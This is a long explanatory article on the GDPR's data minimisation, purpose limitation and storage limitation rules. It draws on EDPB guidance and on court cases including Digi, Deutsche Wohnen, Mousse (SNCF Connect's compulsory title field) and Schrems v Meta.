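# Data minimisation: the legal rule, the techniques for meeting it, and the risks of collecting too much

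## What data minimisation requires and where the rule came from

Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In the European Union, the rule is part of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The United Kingdom kept the regulation as domestic law after leaving the EU, and some United States laws now contain comparable limits. The rule sets no fixed limit on the amount of data, so a hospital may lawfully hold thousands of entries about one patient, but a shop can break the law by asking for one unnecessary detail on a form.

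Suppose a web shop's newsletter sign-up form requires an email address and a date of birth. The shop needs the address to send the newsletter, but it doesn't need the date of birth. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection regulators agree on common guidance, gives almost the same example in its leaflet *Data protection by design & by default* (2026). The EDPB says a web form that exists only to send a receipt should not have a compulsory date-of-birth field.

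Both of the shop's fields are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A birthday alone identifies nobody, but it becomes personal data once the shop stores it beside an email address. The subscriber is the data subject. The shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. If it hires a mailing company to send the newsletter, that company is a processor acting on the shop's behalf. Processing legally covers practically anything done with the data, including collection, recording, use, disclosure and erasure. It also includes storage, so the shop is processing the birthdays even if no employee ever looks at them.

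The shop also needs a legal basis, at least one of six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the controller's legitimate interests where the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Newsletters usually rely on consent. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Date of birth is not a special category. If the shop sold medicines and asked subscribers about their illnesses, it would have to satisfy Article 9 as well as Article 6.

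### The purpose sets the measure

Article 5(1) of the GDPR contains the principles that apply to all processing, whatever its legal basis. Point (b), purpose limitation, requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Point (c), data minimisation, requires that the data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Point (e), storage limitation, lets the controller keep the data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for those purposes.

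These rules depend on one another, starting with the purpose. *Explaining data minimisation* (Rijo, 2026) argues that necessity can't be judged until the controller has specified why it is processing the data. To send a newsletter, the shop needs only an email address, and needs it only until the subscriber leaves, when the purpose ends. If the shop promises subscribers a birthday voucher, it also needs the day and month of birth, but not the year. If it sells wine and has to keep minors off the list, it needs to know that a subscriber is old enough, but perhaps not their exact age. The rules require a specified purpose because one as loose as "improving our services" would justify collecting almost any field.

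Points (b) and (e) make allowances for public-interest archives, scientific and historical research, and statistics. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer. Point (c) contains no such allowance, so they must still limit themselves to the data they need.

Commentators disagree about the word "adequate". Rijo reads it as setting a minimum, so collecting too little data to deliver the service also breaks the rule. The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, reads it as a further limit: even when every item is relevant and necessary, the extent of the processing must bear a reasonable relationship to the purpose. The German version of the article uses *angemessen*, which is closer to "appropriate" or "proportionate", and this probably explains part of the disagreement. Both readings give the same result for the newsletter,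 but they give different results when a controller can show that it needs a great deal of data for a fairly trivial aim.

### Accountability, design and defaults

Under the accountability rule in Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for following the principles and must "be able to demonstrate" that it does. In practice the shop has to show why it asks for a date of birth, rather than the subscriber having to prove that the field is unnecessary. Processors must respect the principles too, according to *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a companion commentary on Helbing's site, but the duty to demonstrate compliance falls expressly on the controller.

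The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25* (2020) give the example of a bookshop that starts selling online. The owner uses a standard contact form and makes every field mandatory, including date of birth, phone number and home address. If customers pay up front, the shop doesn't need their date of birth or phone number, and it may not require them unless it can clearly demonstrate some other need. It needs an address to deliver a printed book but not for an eBook, which the customer downloads, so the owner makes two order forms, one with an address field and one without.

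That redesign is an example of what Article 25 requires. Controllers must build the principles into their systems (data protection by design) and set the defaults so that those systems process only the data each purpose needs (data protection by default). The default applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the number of people with access. The EDPB's leaflet gives examples for each. A company that uses a customer's location to show the nearest store should not also use it for personalised advertising unless the customer opts in. Systems should delete data automatically when its retention period expires.

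A controller that installs off-the-shelf software still has this duty. It should assess the product and switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit the intended purposes. Article 25 also covers systems that predate the GDPR. Controllers may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason for doing nothing.

### From "not excessive" to "necessary"

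European governments began writing rules of this kind in the 1970s, as offices moved their files onto computers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on data protection in the private sector in 1973 and another for the public sector in 1974. By 1979, seven of its members had general data protection laws, including France, West Germany and Sweden.

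The first principles with wider international backing came in 1980 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included the United States and Japan. Its non-binding guidelines state that "There should be limits to the collection of personal data" but give no measure for those limits. Under a separate principle, data should be relevant to their purposes. The guidelines use the word "necessary" only to describe how accurate, complete and current data should be for those purposes. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, it kept all eight basic principles.

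In January 1981 the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, turned similar ideas into a treaty. It required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" in relation to the purposes for which they were stored. This standard applied to what an organisation held and much less clearly to what it asked for, because collecting information mostly fell outside the treaty's notion of processing, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981). The treaty bound states, which had to pass laws of their own, and gave individuals no rights that they could invoke directly. The report already framed the limit in terms of necessity, saying that organisations should refrain from storing information "which is not necessary for the given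 purpose". According to the report, the treaty's references to purposes also meant that nobody should store data for undefined ones.

The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) kept the phrase "not excessive" but applied it to collecting data as well as storing it, because the directive counted collection as processing. It required that data not be excessive for the purposes for which organisations collected them or later used them. The European Commission had proposed the directive in 1990 because it feared that diverging national laws would hinder the internal market. Member states still had to write the directive into national law, with some freedom over the details.

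German law had meanwhile gone further. Section 3a of the old Federal Data Protection Act contained a principle of data economy, which aimed to avoid personal data and applied to the design and organisation of processing. Helbing argues that the GDPR gave up this aim, because its minimisation rule depends solely on the purpose of the processing. That seems right, but the loss is limited, because the EDPB lists data avoidance first among its minimisation measures and Article 25 now covers design. The GDPR's minimisation rule no longer puts general pressure on companies to choose purposes that need less data. A company with a legitimate purpose that needs a lot of data may collect what that purpose needs, and data minimisation offers little ground for objecting to the choice of purpose, apart from the proportionality check that Helbing finds in "adequate".

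The directive's phrase "not excessive" left room for data that were useful but dispensable, and the GDPR's "limited to what is necessary" removes it. Helbing agrees that the new text is narrower but thinks it mostly confirms existing law, since five of the six legal bases already require necessity. The directive's list of legal bases also included this requirement for all but consent, which does not itself confine the data to what is necessary. If Helbing is right, the new wording matters most in cases like the newsletter, where the shop relies on consent and only Article 5 bars it from collecting the extra field.

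The GDPR probably changed enforcement more than it changed the definition. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the 1995 directive, and notes that few companies had complied with the directive because its fines were so small. The older phrase "not excessive" survives in the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+*, the modernised treaty that opened for signature in October 2018.

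### Security, consent and anonymisation

Data minimisation is a separate requirement from security, which is the measure controllers most often assume already covers it. Article 5(1)(f) makes security a principle of its own, as Convention 108 did by placing it in a separate article. If the shop encrypts its subscribers' birthdays and lets only one employee read them, its security may be excellent, but it still holds data it does not need. The two principles support each other, because nobody can steal a field that the shop never collected. They overlap in one area, access, because the EDPB treats restricting staff to the data their duties require as both a minimisation measure and a security measure.

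Consent does not remove the duty to minimise data either. It supplies a legal basis, but as Hoofnagle and colleagues point out, the principles of Article 5 still apply after a person has agreed. Ticking a box therefore does not make a subscriber's birthday necessary for the newsletter. Consent can, however, add a purpose. A subscriber who signs up for a birthday voucher has given the shop a reason to know the date. Article 7(4) discourages shops from forcing that consent, because a regulator or court judging whether it was freely given must take the utmost account of whether the service was conditional on consent to processing that the contract did not require.

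Anonymised data fall outside data protection law because no one can reasonably identify a person from them. The EDPB therefore accepts anonymisation as an alternative to deletion, as long as the controller keeps checking the risk of re-identification. Reducing personal data does not by itself make them anonymous, and minimisation applies for as long as they remain personal. The EDPB gives the example of a transport company that wants statistics on passengers' routes. The company stops storing the ticket identifier so that it can no longer link one traveller's trips. In thinly populated areas, where a single route may still identify someone, it also removes the beginning and end of the journey. Pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and stores the key separately, lowers the risk of identification, but the data remain personal for anyone who can get the key.

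### Who applies the law

Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator such as France's CNIL or Italy's Garante. This independence is a constitutional requirement under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A subscriber who objects to the date-of-birth field can complain to the authority, which can investigate, order the shop to change its form and fine it. The shop can then challenge the decision in a national court.

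The EDPB brings these authorities together and replaced an advisory working party that the 1995 directive had set up. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it describes the examples in its guidelines on Article 25 as "neither exhaustive nor binding". A controller would still be unwise to disregard the guidelines, because the regulators who agree them also decide the cases.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settles what the GDPR means. National courts refer questions to it, and its answers bind courts in every member state. In January 2025 it ruled on a field similar to the shop's, in a case where the French rail operator SNCF Connect had made ticket buyers choose between *Monsieur* and *Madame*. Rijo recounts that the Court did not find the title objectively indispensable. The Court's new rulings no longer bind courts in the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner's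 Office (ICO) enforces the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The British wording of purpose limitation already differs slightly from the EU's.

The EU text may also change. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as simplification. The governments will next negotiate with the European Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

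## How the stated purpose limits reuse and retention

How strict data minimisation is depends on the stated purpose, so it matters what the GDPR means by "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes. The most detailed official interpretation of that phrase is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, was interpreting the 1995 directive, but the GDPR repeats the phrase unchanged and includes much of the Working Party's method for judging reuse.

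### Specified, explicit and legitimate

A specified purpose is detailed enough to show which processing it covers and which it doesn't, and the controller must decide on it by the time it collects the data. According to the Working Party, "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail.

"Improving our services" is too broad a purpose to limit what a firm collects. A firm that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables might ask customers for their age, household income and browsing history. Any of these might help it improve something, so the stated purpose excludes none of them, and a regulator can't use it to judge whether the firm needs the income figure. A narrower purpose, such as "choosing next month's vegetables from the past year's orders", would rule out asking about income. Developers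 of general-purpose AI models have particular trouble stating a specific purpose because they can't list in advance everything the models will do.

How detailed a stated purpose must be depends on the situation. A firm doesn't need to explain at length that it will use an address for delivery, and the Working Party warns that long, legalistic descriptions tend to work as disclaimers. A controller may group related operations, such as packing, delivery and billing, under one overall purpose, but it should not include activities only remotely connected to the original purpose. If it has separate purposes, it must test the data against each one, so a phone number the driver needs is not automatically available to the marketing department.

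A purpose is explicit if the controller has expressed it clearly enough for its staff, its processors, the regulator and the customers to understand it in the same way. Controllers usually state the purpose in a privacy notice, though the Working Party accepts other forms. The notice is strong but not conclusive evidence of the purpose. If it is misleading or contradicts itself, regulators have to work out the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect, so a bad or missing notice gives the controller no extra freedom.

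To be legitimate, a purpose must have one of the six legal bases in Article 6 and also comply with the rest of the law, including employment, consumer and anti-discrimination law. An employer who asks applicants about their family plans to avoid hiring women who may become pregnant has a specific purpose, but that purpose is illegal.

### The five factors for reuse

The law prohibits incompatible reuse rather than requiring reuse to be compatible, which suggests to the Working Party that legislators wanted to give controllers some flexibility. A new purpose can differ from the old one without being incompatible with it.

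The Working Party's example of the vegetable firm covers three kinds of reuse. The firm reuses the customer's address and bank details each week to deliver the box and take payment, which needs no analysis. It might also want to email personalised offers for its dairy products, or pass customers' names, phone numbers and purchase histories to a nearby organic butcher. Both plans need a proper assessment, and the two may have different outcomes. In the third case, the firm installs software that detects what computer a customer uses and secretly gives Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users. The Working Party considers this obviously incompatible with the original purpose.

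For doubtful cases, Article 6(4) lists five factors: the link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for data subjects, and the safeguards. Other circumstances can count too. A controller can skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new use, or if an EU or national law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests in Article 23(1), such as national security or the prevention of crime.

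These exceptions are narrower than the European Commission first proposed. Its draft of Article 6(4) would have allowed incompatible reuse on any new legal basis except legitimate interest, so a controller could have made an incompatible use lawful by writing it into a new contract. The Working Party wanted the paragraph deleted and recommended putting its own list of factors into the law. The final text includes that list, with one of its four factors split in two, and keeps exceptions only for consent and legislation.

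Suppose the vegetable firm now wants to use its delivery addresses to estimate how reliably households on each street pay their debts, and to sell the resulting credit scores to a lender.

The link between delivering food and predicting default is very weak, since the two purposes have little in common beyond the customer. It would be stronger if the firm only wanted to check whether its own customers had unpaid bills before sending more boxes.

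To assess context, the Working Party asks what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect. Customers gave their addresses to have a box delivered. The Working Party also considers the balance of power, including how easily the customer could have gone elsewhere. That helps the firm a little, because changing vegetable suppliers is easy, but customers can't leave over a use they don't know about.

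The firm's strongest argument is the nature of the data, since an address is not a special category of data and neighbours and postal workers already know it. But a street can stand in for income or ethnic origin, and a credit score would use it that way.

The consequences weigh heavily against the plan, since someone could lose a loan, or pay more for one, because of their neighbours' debts. The consequences the Working Party considers include decisions by third parties, exclusion, discrimination and even the distress people feel when they lose control of their information.

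The firm could encrypt the file or replace names with codes, both safeguards that Article 6(4) mentions. Encryption would protect the file from thieves. The codes would have to be reversible, because the lender needs to match each score to an applicant. The Working Party gives most weight to what it calls functional separation, meaning measures that stop anyone from using the data to make decisions about individuals. Those measures would defeat the project, because the lender needs the scores to make decisions about applicants.

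The firm would therefore have to ask each customer for consent, and even then it could use only the data needed for the scoring. If the firm instead counts addresses by district to decide where to open a second depot, this purpose is close to the original one, few customers would be surprised, and the firm can work with totals rather than data about individual households. That reuse is compatible with the original purpose, and under recital 50 of the GDPR it needs no legal basis beyond the one that covered the original collection.

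### The presumption for research and statistics

Article 5(1)(b) creates a presumption that later use for archives, research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose. A hospital that recorded blood pressure to treat its patients can study those records years later without assessing the five factors.

The presumption depends on the safeguards in Article 89(1), which must in particular ensure data minimisation. Researchers must use data that no longer identify anyone if their work can be done that way. If it can't, pseudonymisation is the measure the article mentions by name. The presumption settles only the question of purpose, so the hospital still needs an exception under Article 9, because blood pressure readings are health data.

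In 2013 the Working Party stressed that the directive's version of this rule was not a general licence for research. The main condition was that neither the controller nor anyone else should use the data to support measures or decisions about a particular individual, even helpful ones. The GDPR keeps that condition for statistics in recital 162. The condition matters because the Working Party reads "statistical purposes" broadly enough to include commercial analysis of website traffic. The vegetable firm may compile statistics on which districts order the most leeks. Its credit scores would fail the condition whatever it called them, because the lender would apply them to a particular household.

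I think this presumption is consistent with the Working Party's rejection of "future research" as too vague, despite some tension between them. A controller may not collect extra data in case a study could use them, but it may later use data for research if it collected them for a specific purpose.

### Digi and the forgotten test database

Reuse and retention are separate questions, as a Hungarian case shows. In April 2018 Digi, one of the country's leading internet and television providers, had a server failure. To run tests and correct the errors, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new database. It did not delete the copy after fixing the problem.

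In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed the data of around 322,000 people, and sent one line from its test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the database and reported the breach. In May 2020 the Hungarian supervisory authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. The authority found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation by keeping the database for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

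Digi went to court in Budapest, and the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to read the two principles. The Court of Justice answered in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original, because it guaranteed access to subscriber data until the errors were corrected. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The Court of Justice relied on the Budapest court's finding that Digi had made the copy to run tests and correct errors, and assessed that purpose against the original one, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts.

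The Court found a specific link between the two purposes, since errors in a subscriber database can damage the service that customers are paying for. Customers could expect their provider to fix such errors. The file contained no sign that the data were sensitive, that copying them had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Court left those points for the Budapest court to verify. Purpose limitation therefore did not rule out the test database, provided the reuse passed the Article 6(4) test.

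The storage limitation principle did bar Digi from keeping the database. The principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a controller must comply with all of them. Processing that starts out lawful can become unlawful once the data have served their purpose. Digi said it had overlooked the database, but the Court held that this was irrelevant to whether it had kept the data too long.

The Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation but upheld the one on storage, according to the Budapest lawyer Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. In June 2023 the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints, which also reflected poor security, including a vulnerability that had been known for nine years. Halász reports that the court also thought meeting even one of the Article 6(4) factors might be enough. Controllers would be rash to rely on that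 view, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's review of all the factors and the Working Party's position that controllers should weigh the relevant ones together.

### From a purpose to a retention period

The GDPR does not list retention periods, so the controller has to derive each one. The controller identifies the purpose of each item of data and the event that ends that purpose, then checks whether any other purpose remains. Under *Digi*, it must be able to demonstrate that it keeps data only as long as a purpose requires.

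The vegetable firm mainly needs the delivery address until the last box arrives, though it may still need it for a few weeks afterwards to deal with complaints or a missing payment. It can delete bank details once the final payment clears. It must keep invoices longer because tax law requires it to keep its accounts, but that duty doesn't cover the customer's note about where to hide the spare key. Since one customer's data needs several retention periods, a single rule such as "delete everything after ten years" is almost certainly too long for some of it. Article 13 requires the firm to tell customers the period, or at least the criteria for setting it. The same reasoning applies to CCTV recordings or a chatbot's logs, and in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) the Court of Justice refused to let a social network use personal data for advertising without a time limit.

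Legal duties to keep data count as additional purposes, and under Article 6(3) the law that creates such a duty may itself set "storage periods". Such a law extends retention beyond what the controller's own business needs. The EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, for instance, requires banks to keep the documents they used to identify a customer, such as a passport scan, for five years after the relationship ends. The directive also caps retention, because the bank must then delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise, and national law can add at most five more years. The duty to keep the scan doesn't give the bank a reason to use it for anything else.

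### Deutsche Wohnen's archive

The best-known dispute about retention concerns Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin housing company that stored tenants' documents in an archive with no function for deleting them. The files included pay slips, extracts from employment contracts, bank statements, and tax, social insurance and health insurance data, according to the Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) in *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026). The commissioner warned the company about the archive before fining it €14.5 million in October 2019.

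A landlord looks at pay slips to decide whether an applicant can afford the rent, and that purpose ends when the tenancy begins. Die Zeit's *Deutsche Wohnen* (2026) reports that the commissioner applied this reasoning to proofs of identity and solvency. The commissioner said the company should have deleted them as soon as the tenancy was in place, and pointed to 15 individual cases from spot checks.

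In February 2021 the Berlin regional court dropped the proceedings against Deutsche Wohnen on procedural grounds without examining the breaches, according to the BlnBDI's *Bußgeldbescheid gegen Deutsche Wohnen SE* (2021). In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (C-807/21) that regulators can fine a company directly, without proving that a particular manager broke the rules, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Both sides have described this ruling as a victory, with some justification. An appeal against the 2021 decision then succeeded in Berlin's higher court, according to the BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2024*, and the case went back for a trial on the facts.

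On 9 June 2026 the regional court confirmed the breach and cut the fine to €900,000, about 6% of the original. It found that Deutsche Wohnen had violated data minimisation and storage limitation, and that better protection and timely deletion of former tenants' data had been reasonable and technically possible. *Deutsche Wohnen kommt mit blauem Auge davon* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the court as calling the breach intentional. The court lowered the fine because the company had brought in outside auditors and IT specialists to convert its systems, and because the violations fell in the GDPR's introductory phase, when the commissioner's office was itself struggling to adapt. Both sides could still appeal, according to *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (MLex, 2026).

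The company argued, in part, that its duties conflicted. Latham & Watkins' *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026), an account by the company's own lawyers, says that tax authorities and auditors require companies to keep, in unalterable form, the same documents that the commissioner wanted deleted early. The firm adds that Deutsche Wohnen had spent over €4 million on converting the archive by May 2018, had stopped copying identity and credit documents in 2017, and had suffered no breach. The conflict is real for rent accounts and invoices. It is harder to see why an auditor would need a former tenant's health insurance data, but an archive that can't delete anything keeps both. The low fine probably reflects the timing, nine months at the very start of the GDPR, more than how courts will treat such an archive today.

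### Data whose value appears later

The usual objection to these limits is that controllers often discover uses for data only after collecting them. A firm that must state its purposes in advance will miss unforeseeable uses, including some that would benefit the people whose data it holds.

In *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), a press release that accompanied the opinion, the Article 29 Working Party acknowledged that existing data "may be genuinely useful for other purposes" and presented the compatibility test as the way to allow for this. *Digi* supports that approach, since the Hungarian broadband company could lawfully reuse customers' data to repair a server failure that nobody had in mind when signing up. The law is even more permissive about reuse for research and statistics.

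Critics can fairly object that the outcome of a test with five open-ended factors is hard to predict. The Working Party found that member states had applied the old rule differently. But it also considered a more mechanical test, which would compare the new use with the original wording, and expected controllers to respond by drafting ever broader and more legalistic purposes. Vague purposes such as "improving our services" would then return.

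The objection has more force against storage limitation. The compatibility test helps a controller only if it still has the data when it thinks of a new use. A company is not allowed to keep records just in case they become useful, so some discoveries will never be made. The law allows longer storage for research and indefinite storage of anonymised data, which reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. The size of the loss is unclear, and it may be smaller than the objection suggests, because many firms don't know what data they already have. Hoofnagle and colleagues expect the GDPR to lead some businesses to use more data, once complying with it has shown them what their records are worth.

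## How courts and regulators decide which data is necessary

Courts and regulators can measure data against a specific purpose. The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for that purpose, and each requirement excludes something different.

### Too little, irrelevant or dispensable

If a railway's booking form offers disabled passengers who need help boarding only a box marked "assistance needed", platform staff won't know whether to bring a ramp or guide a blind passenger to the door. Commentators who read "adequate" as setting a minimum would consider this data inadequate for its purpose. Too little data usually does harm by causing a mistake about someone. For example, a debt collector that knows only a name and a town may pursue the wrong person. It should then either obtain a detail that tells the two people apart, such as a date of birth, or stop. Asking for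 that detail is consistent with data minimisation because the collector can't achieve its purpose without it.

Data are relevant if they have a real connection with the purpose. A passenger's employer has nothing to do with boarding a train, so the railway can't ask about it for that purpose, even if the information would be useful for marketing.

Most disputes are about necessity, which rules out even relevant and helpful data if the controller could do without them. The passenger's diagnosis has some bearing on the assistance, but "I use a wheelchair and can't manage steps" gives the staff all the information they need. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), a 2025 case about train tickets, the Court of Justice held that processing is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve its objective "just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's fundamental rights. The English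 wording appears in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, a case summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

The phrase "just as effectively" means controllers don't have to accept an alternative that works less well. In a 2019 case under the old directive (C-708/18), flat owners in Bucharest had put cameras in the shared parts of their building after burglaries and damage to the lift. They had already tried an intercom with magnetic entry cards, and its failure to stop the crimes counted in favour of the cameras. The owners still had to consider whether filming only at night would be enough, and whether they could obscure parts of the picture.

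### Necessity in the legal bases

Every legal basis in Article 6 except consent also requires the processing to be necessary. For each field on a form, a controller relying on one of these other bases must therefore show under Article 6 that it may process the data at all, and under Article 5 that it has limited the data to what the purpose needs. The Court considers less intrusive means under both articles, so a field that fails one test will usually fail the other.

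Firms often argue that data is necessary for a contract because the contract mentions it. The Court rejected that argument in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had objected in 2019 to how Meta collected data about people's activity outside Facebook and merged it with other data about its users, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. Meta argued, among other things, that it had promised users a personalised service and needed the data to provide one.

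The Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the customer is getting. The controller must be able to show why it could not achieve the main object of the contract without the data. It is not enough that the processing is useful or mentioned in the terms of use. Meta could apparently offer Facebook's users an equivalent social network without personalised content, even though they may well like it. Where a contract covers several services that could run independently, the controller has to justify the data for each one. Fieldfisher reports that Meta later changed its legal basis for behavioural advertising in Europe and let users pay to avoid targeted ads.

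The legitimate-interest basis, Article 6(1)(f), is more flexible, and many controllers turn to it when they can't rely on a contract. To use it, a controller must pass all three steps of the Court's test.

The controller first identifies a legitimate interest. The GDPR doesn't define the term, and the Court accepts a wide range of interests, including commercial ones that no statute mentions. When the controller collects people's data, it must also tell them which interest it is pursuing.

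An organisation that relies on a legitimate interest must also show that the processing is necessary for that interest, which depends on whether less intrusive means would achieve it. In a 2024 case (C-621/22), the Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors. The EU Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have informed its members beforehand and asked for their consent.

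The last step is to weigh the controller's interest against those of the people concerned. Their reasonable expectations matter a great deal, as do the scale of the processing, its effect on them and whether they are children. In the Meta case the Court held that social network users can't reasonably expect the network to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even if the service is free. It also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could outweigh users' interests, given how much data was involved. AI developers rely on the same three steps when they train models on personal data without consent.

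### The compulsory title on French train tickets

SNCF Connect sells French rail tickets, season tickets and discount cards online. Customers had to choose *Monsieur* or *Madame* before they could buy. Mousse, an LGBT+ rights association, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL. Mousse argued that the company did not need customers' titles, and that the two options did not fit people who identify with neither.

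The CNIL closed the complaint in March 2021. According to *Arrêt de la Cour* (2025), the French text of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mousse* judgment, the regulator considered the title necessary for the transport contract. It also found that collecting titles was consistent with data minimisation, because companies and public offices customarily address people by title. Mousse challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the dispute to the Court of Justice in 2023.

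The contract argument failed because the railway could address customers politely without knowing their gender, by using a neutral greeting. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release on the case, calls this "a workable and less intrusive solution". The Court accepted that a railway has to communicate with its customers, to send them their tickets, warn them of changes and deal with complaints, and that these messages may need to follow conventions of politeness. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, had pointed out two facts that weakened the railway's position. SNCF Connect apparently used neutral greetings already, and a customer who ticked the wrong title would still get the same journey.

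At the hearing the company added that it may need to know passengers' gender for night trains, some of which have carriages reserved for people of one gender, and for helping disabled passengers. The Court did not reject this purpose, but said the company could ask only the customers who wanted a night train or assistance. Collecting everyone's title was disproportionate and contrary to data minimisation. A real need for data in one part of a firm's business therefore doesn't justify a compulsory field in all the others.

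SNCF Connect also relied on its interest in personalised marketing. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, so the company could have passed the first step if it had told customers about that interest when it collected their titles. The file didn't show whether it had. On necessity, the Court thought that first names and surnames would be enough to personalise the messages. At the balancing step, it said that people buying a train ticket don't expect the seller to process their gender identity, especially just for marketing, and that the marketing interest could not prevail if there was a risk of discrimination. It left the French court to check whether that risk existed.

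The French government joined the company in arguing that necessity should take account of each country's social conventions, to preserve Europe's linguistic and cultural diversity. The Court rejected this argument because Article 6(1)(f) does not mention conventions, and the Court interprets it strictly because it allows processing without consent. The Court also found that neutral greetings would respect the conventions, so leaving out the title would not harm diversity. Custom can help to explain why a company writes politely to its customers, but it can't make an item of data necessary when the company can be polite without it.

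The CNIL also argued that customers who disliked the field could object under Article 21 after buying. The Court held that the right to object could not be used to show that the processing was necessary, because the right applies only to processing that is already lawful, and processing is lawful only if it is necessary. Otherwise a controller could collect whatever data it liked and leave each person to ask it to stop.

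France's Conseil d'État gave its final ruling, *Association Mousse* (2025), on 31 July. The judges acknowledged that many customers probably expect to see their title in a letter, but the company could satisfy them just as well by making the field optional. The judges also considered whether the field was needed to check identity on board, a reason that the Luxembourg judgment had not examined. French transport law lets railways issue tickets in a passenger's name and ask for identification, but the judges found nothing in the file to suggest that a missing title made passengers harder to identify. They annulled the CNIL's decision and sent the complaint back to it. They did not fine SNCF Connect, which told them that it would stop collecting titles by November 2025.

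An optional title field can be consistent with the rule even though the journey doesn't depend on it, because it serves a different purpose. If a passenger wants the railway's letters to address her as "Madame Laurent", the railway has to know her title.

### Advertising data without limits

Three months before *Mousse*, which concerned a single unnecessary field, the Court ruled on a company that collected far more data, in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had accepted Facebook's terms of use. Meta learned which pages people visited on other organisations' websites through small pieces of code it embedded there, known as plug-ins and pixels. Some of these sites were aimed at gay users, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024). Others belonged to political parties, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, and Schrems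 received advertisements for an Austrian politician and advertisements aimed at gay people.

Austria's Supreme Court asked whether data minimisation allowed Meta to combine and analyse all its data on users for targeted advertising. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (EUR-Lex, 2024) that a platform may not do this "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". The ruling covers data from users and third parties, whether collected on or off the platform.

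The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether Meta could justify how long it kept the data, but held that keeping users' data for targeted advertising without any time limit interferes disproportionately with their rights. On the types of data collected, it repeated that a controller may not collect personal data in a general and indiscriminate way. The controller must leave out any data that is not strictly necessary for the advertising, and Article 25 requires it to build that limit into its default settings.

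Because of the word "and" in the ruling, a company that keeps all data for only a year, or a few types of data indefinitely, might argue that it breaks only half of the prohibition. That defence looks weak for unlimited storage, which the Court called disproportionate "in any case". It is probably weak for indiscriminate collection too, because the Court based that limit on a separate line of cases. datenrecht.ch reads the ruling as an outright ban on the most extensive kind of processing, which the Court imposed instead of leaving national judges to balance the interests. That reading fits the text, and it means that the ruling doesn't settle how much data a more restrained advertiser may keep.

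Article 9 lets controllers process sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the Court held that this did not let Meta process other data about his orientation, which it had gathered from partner websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising.

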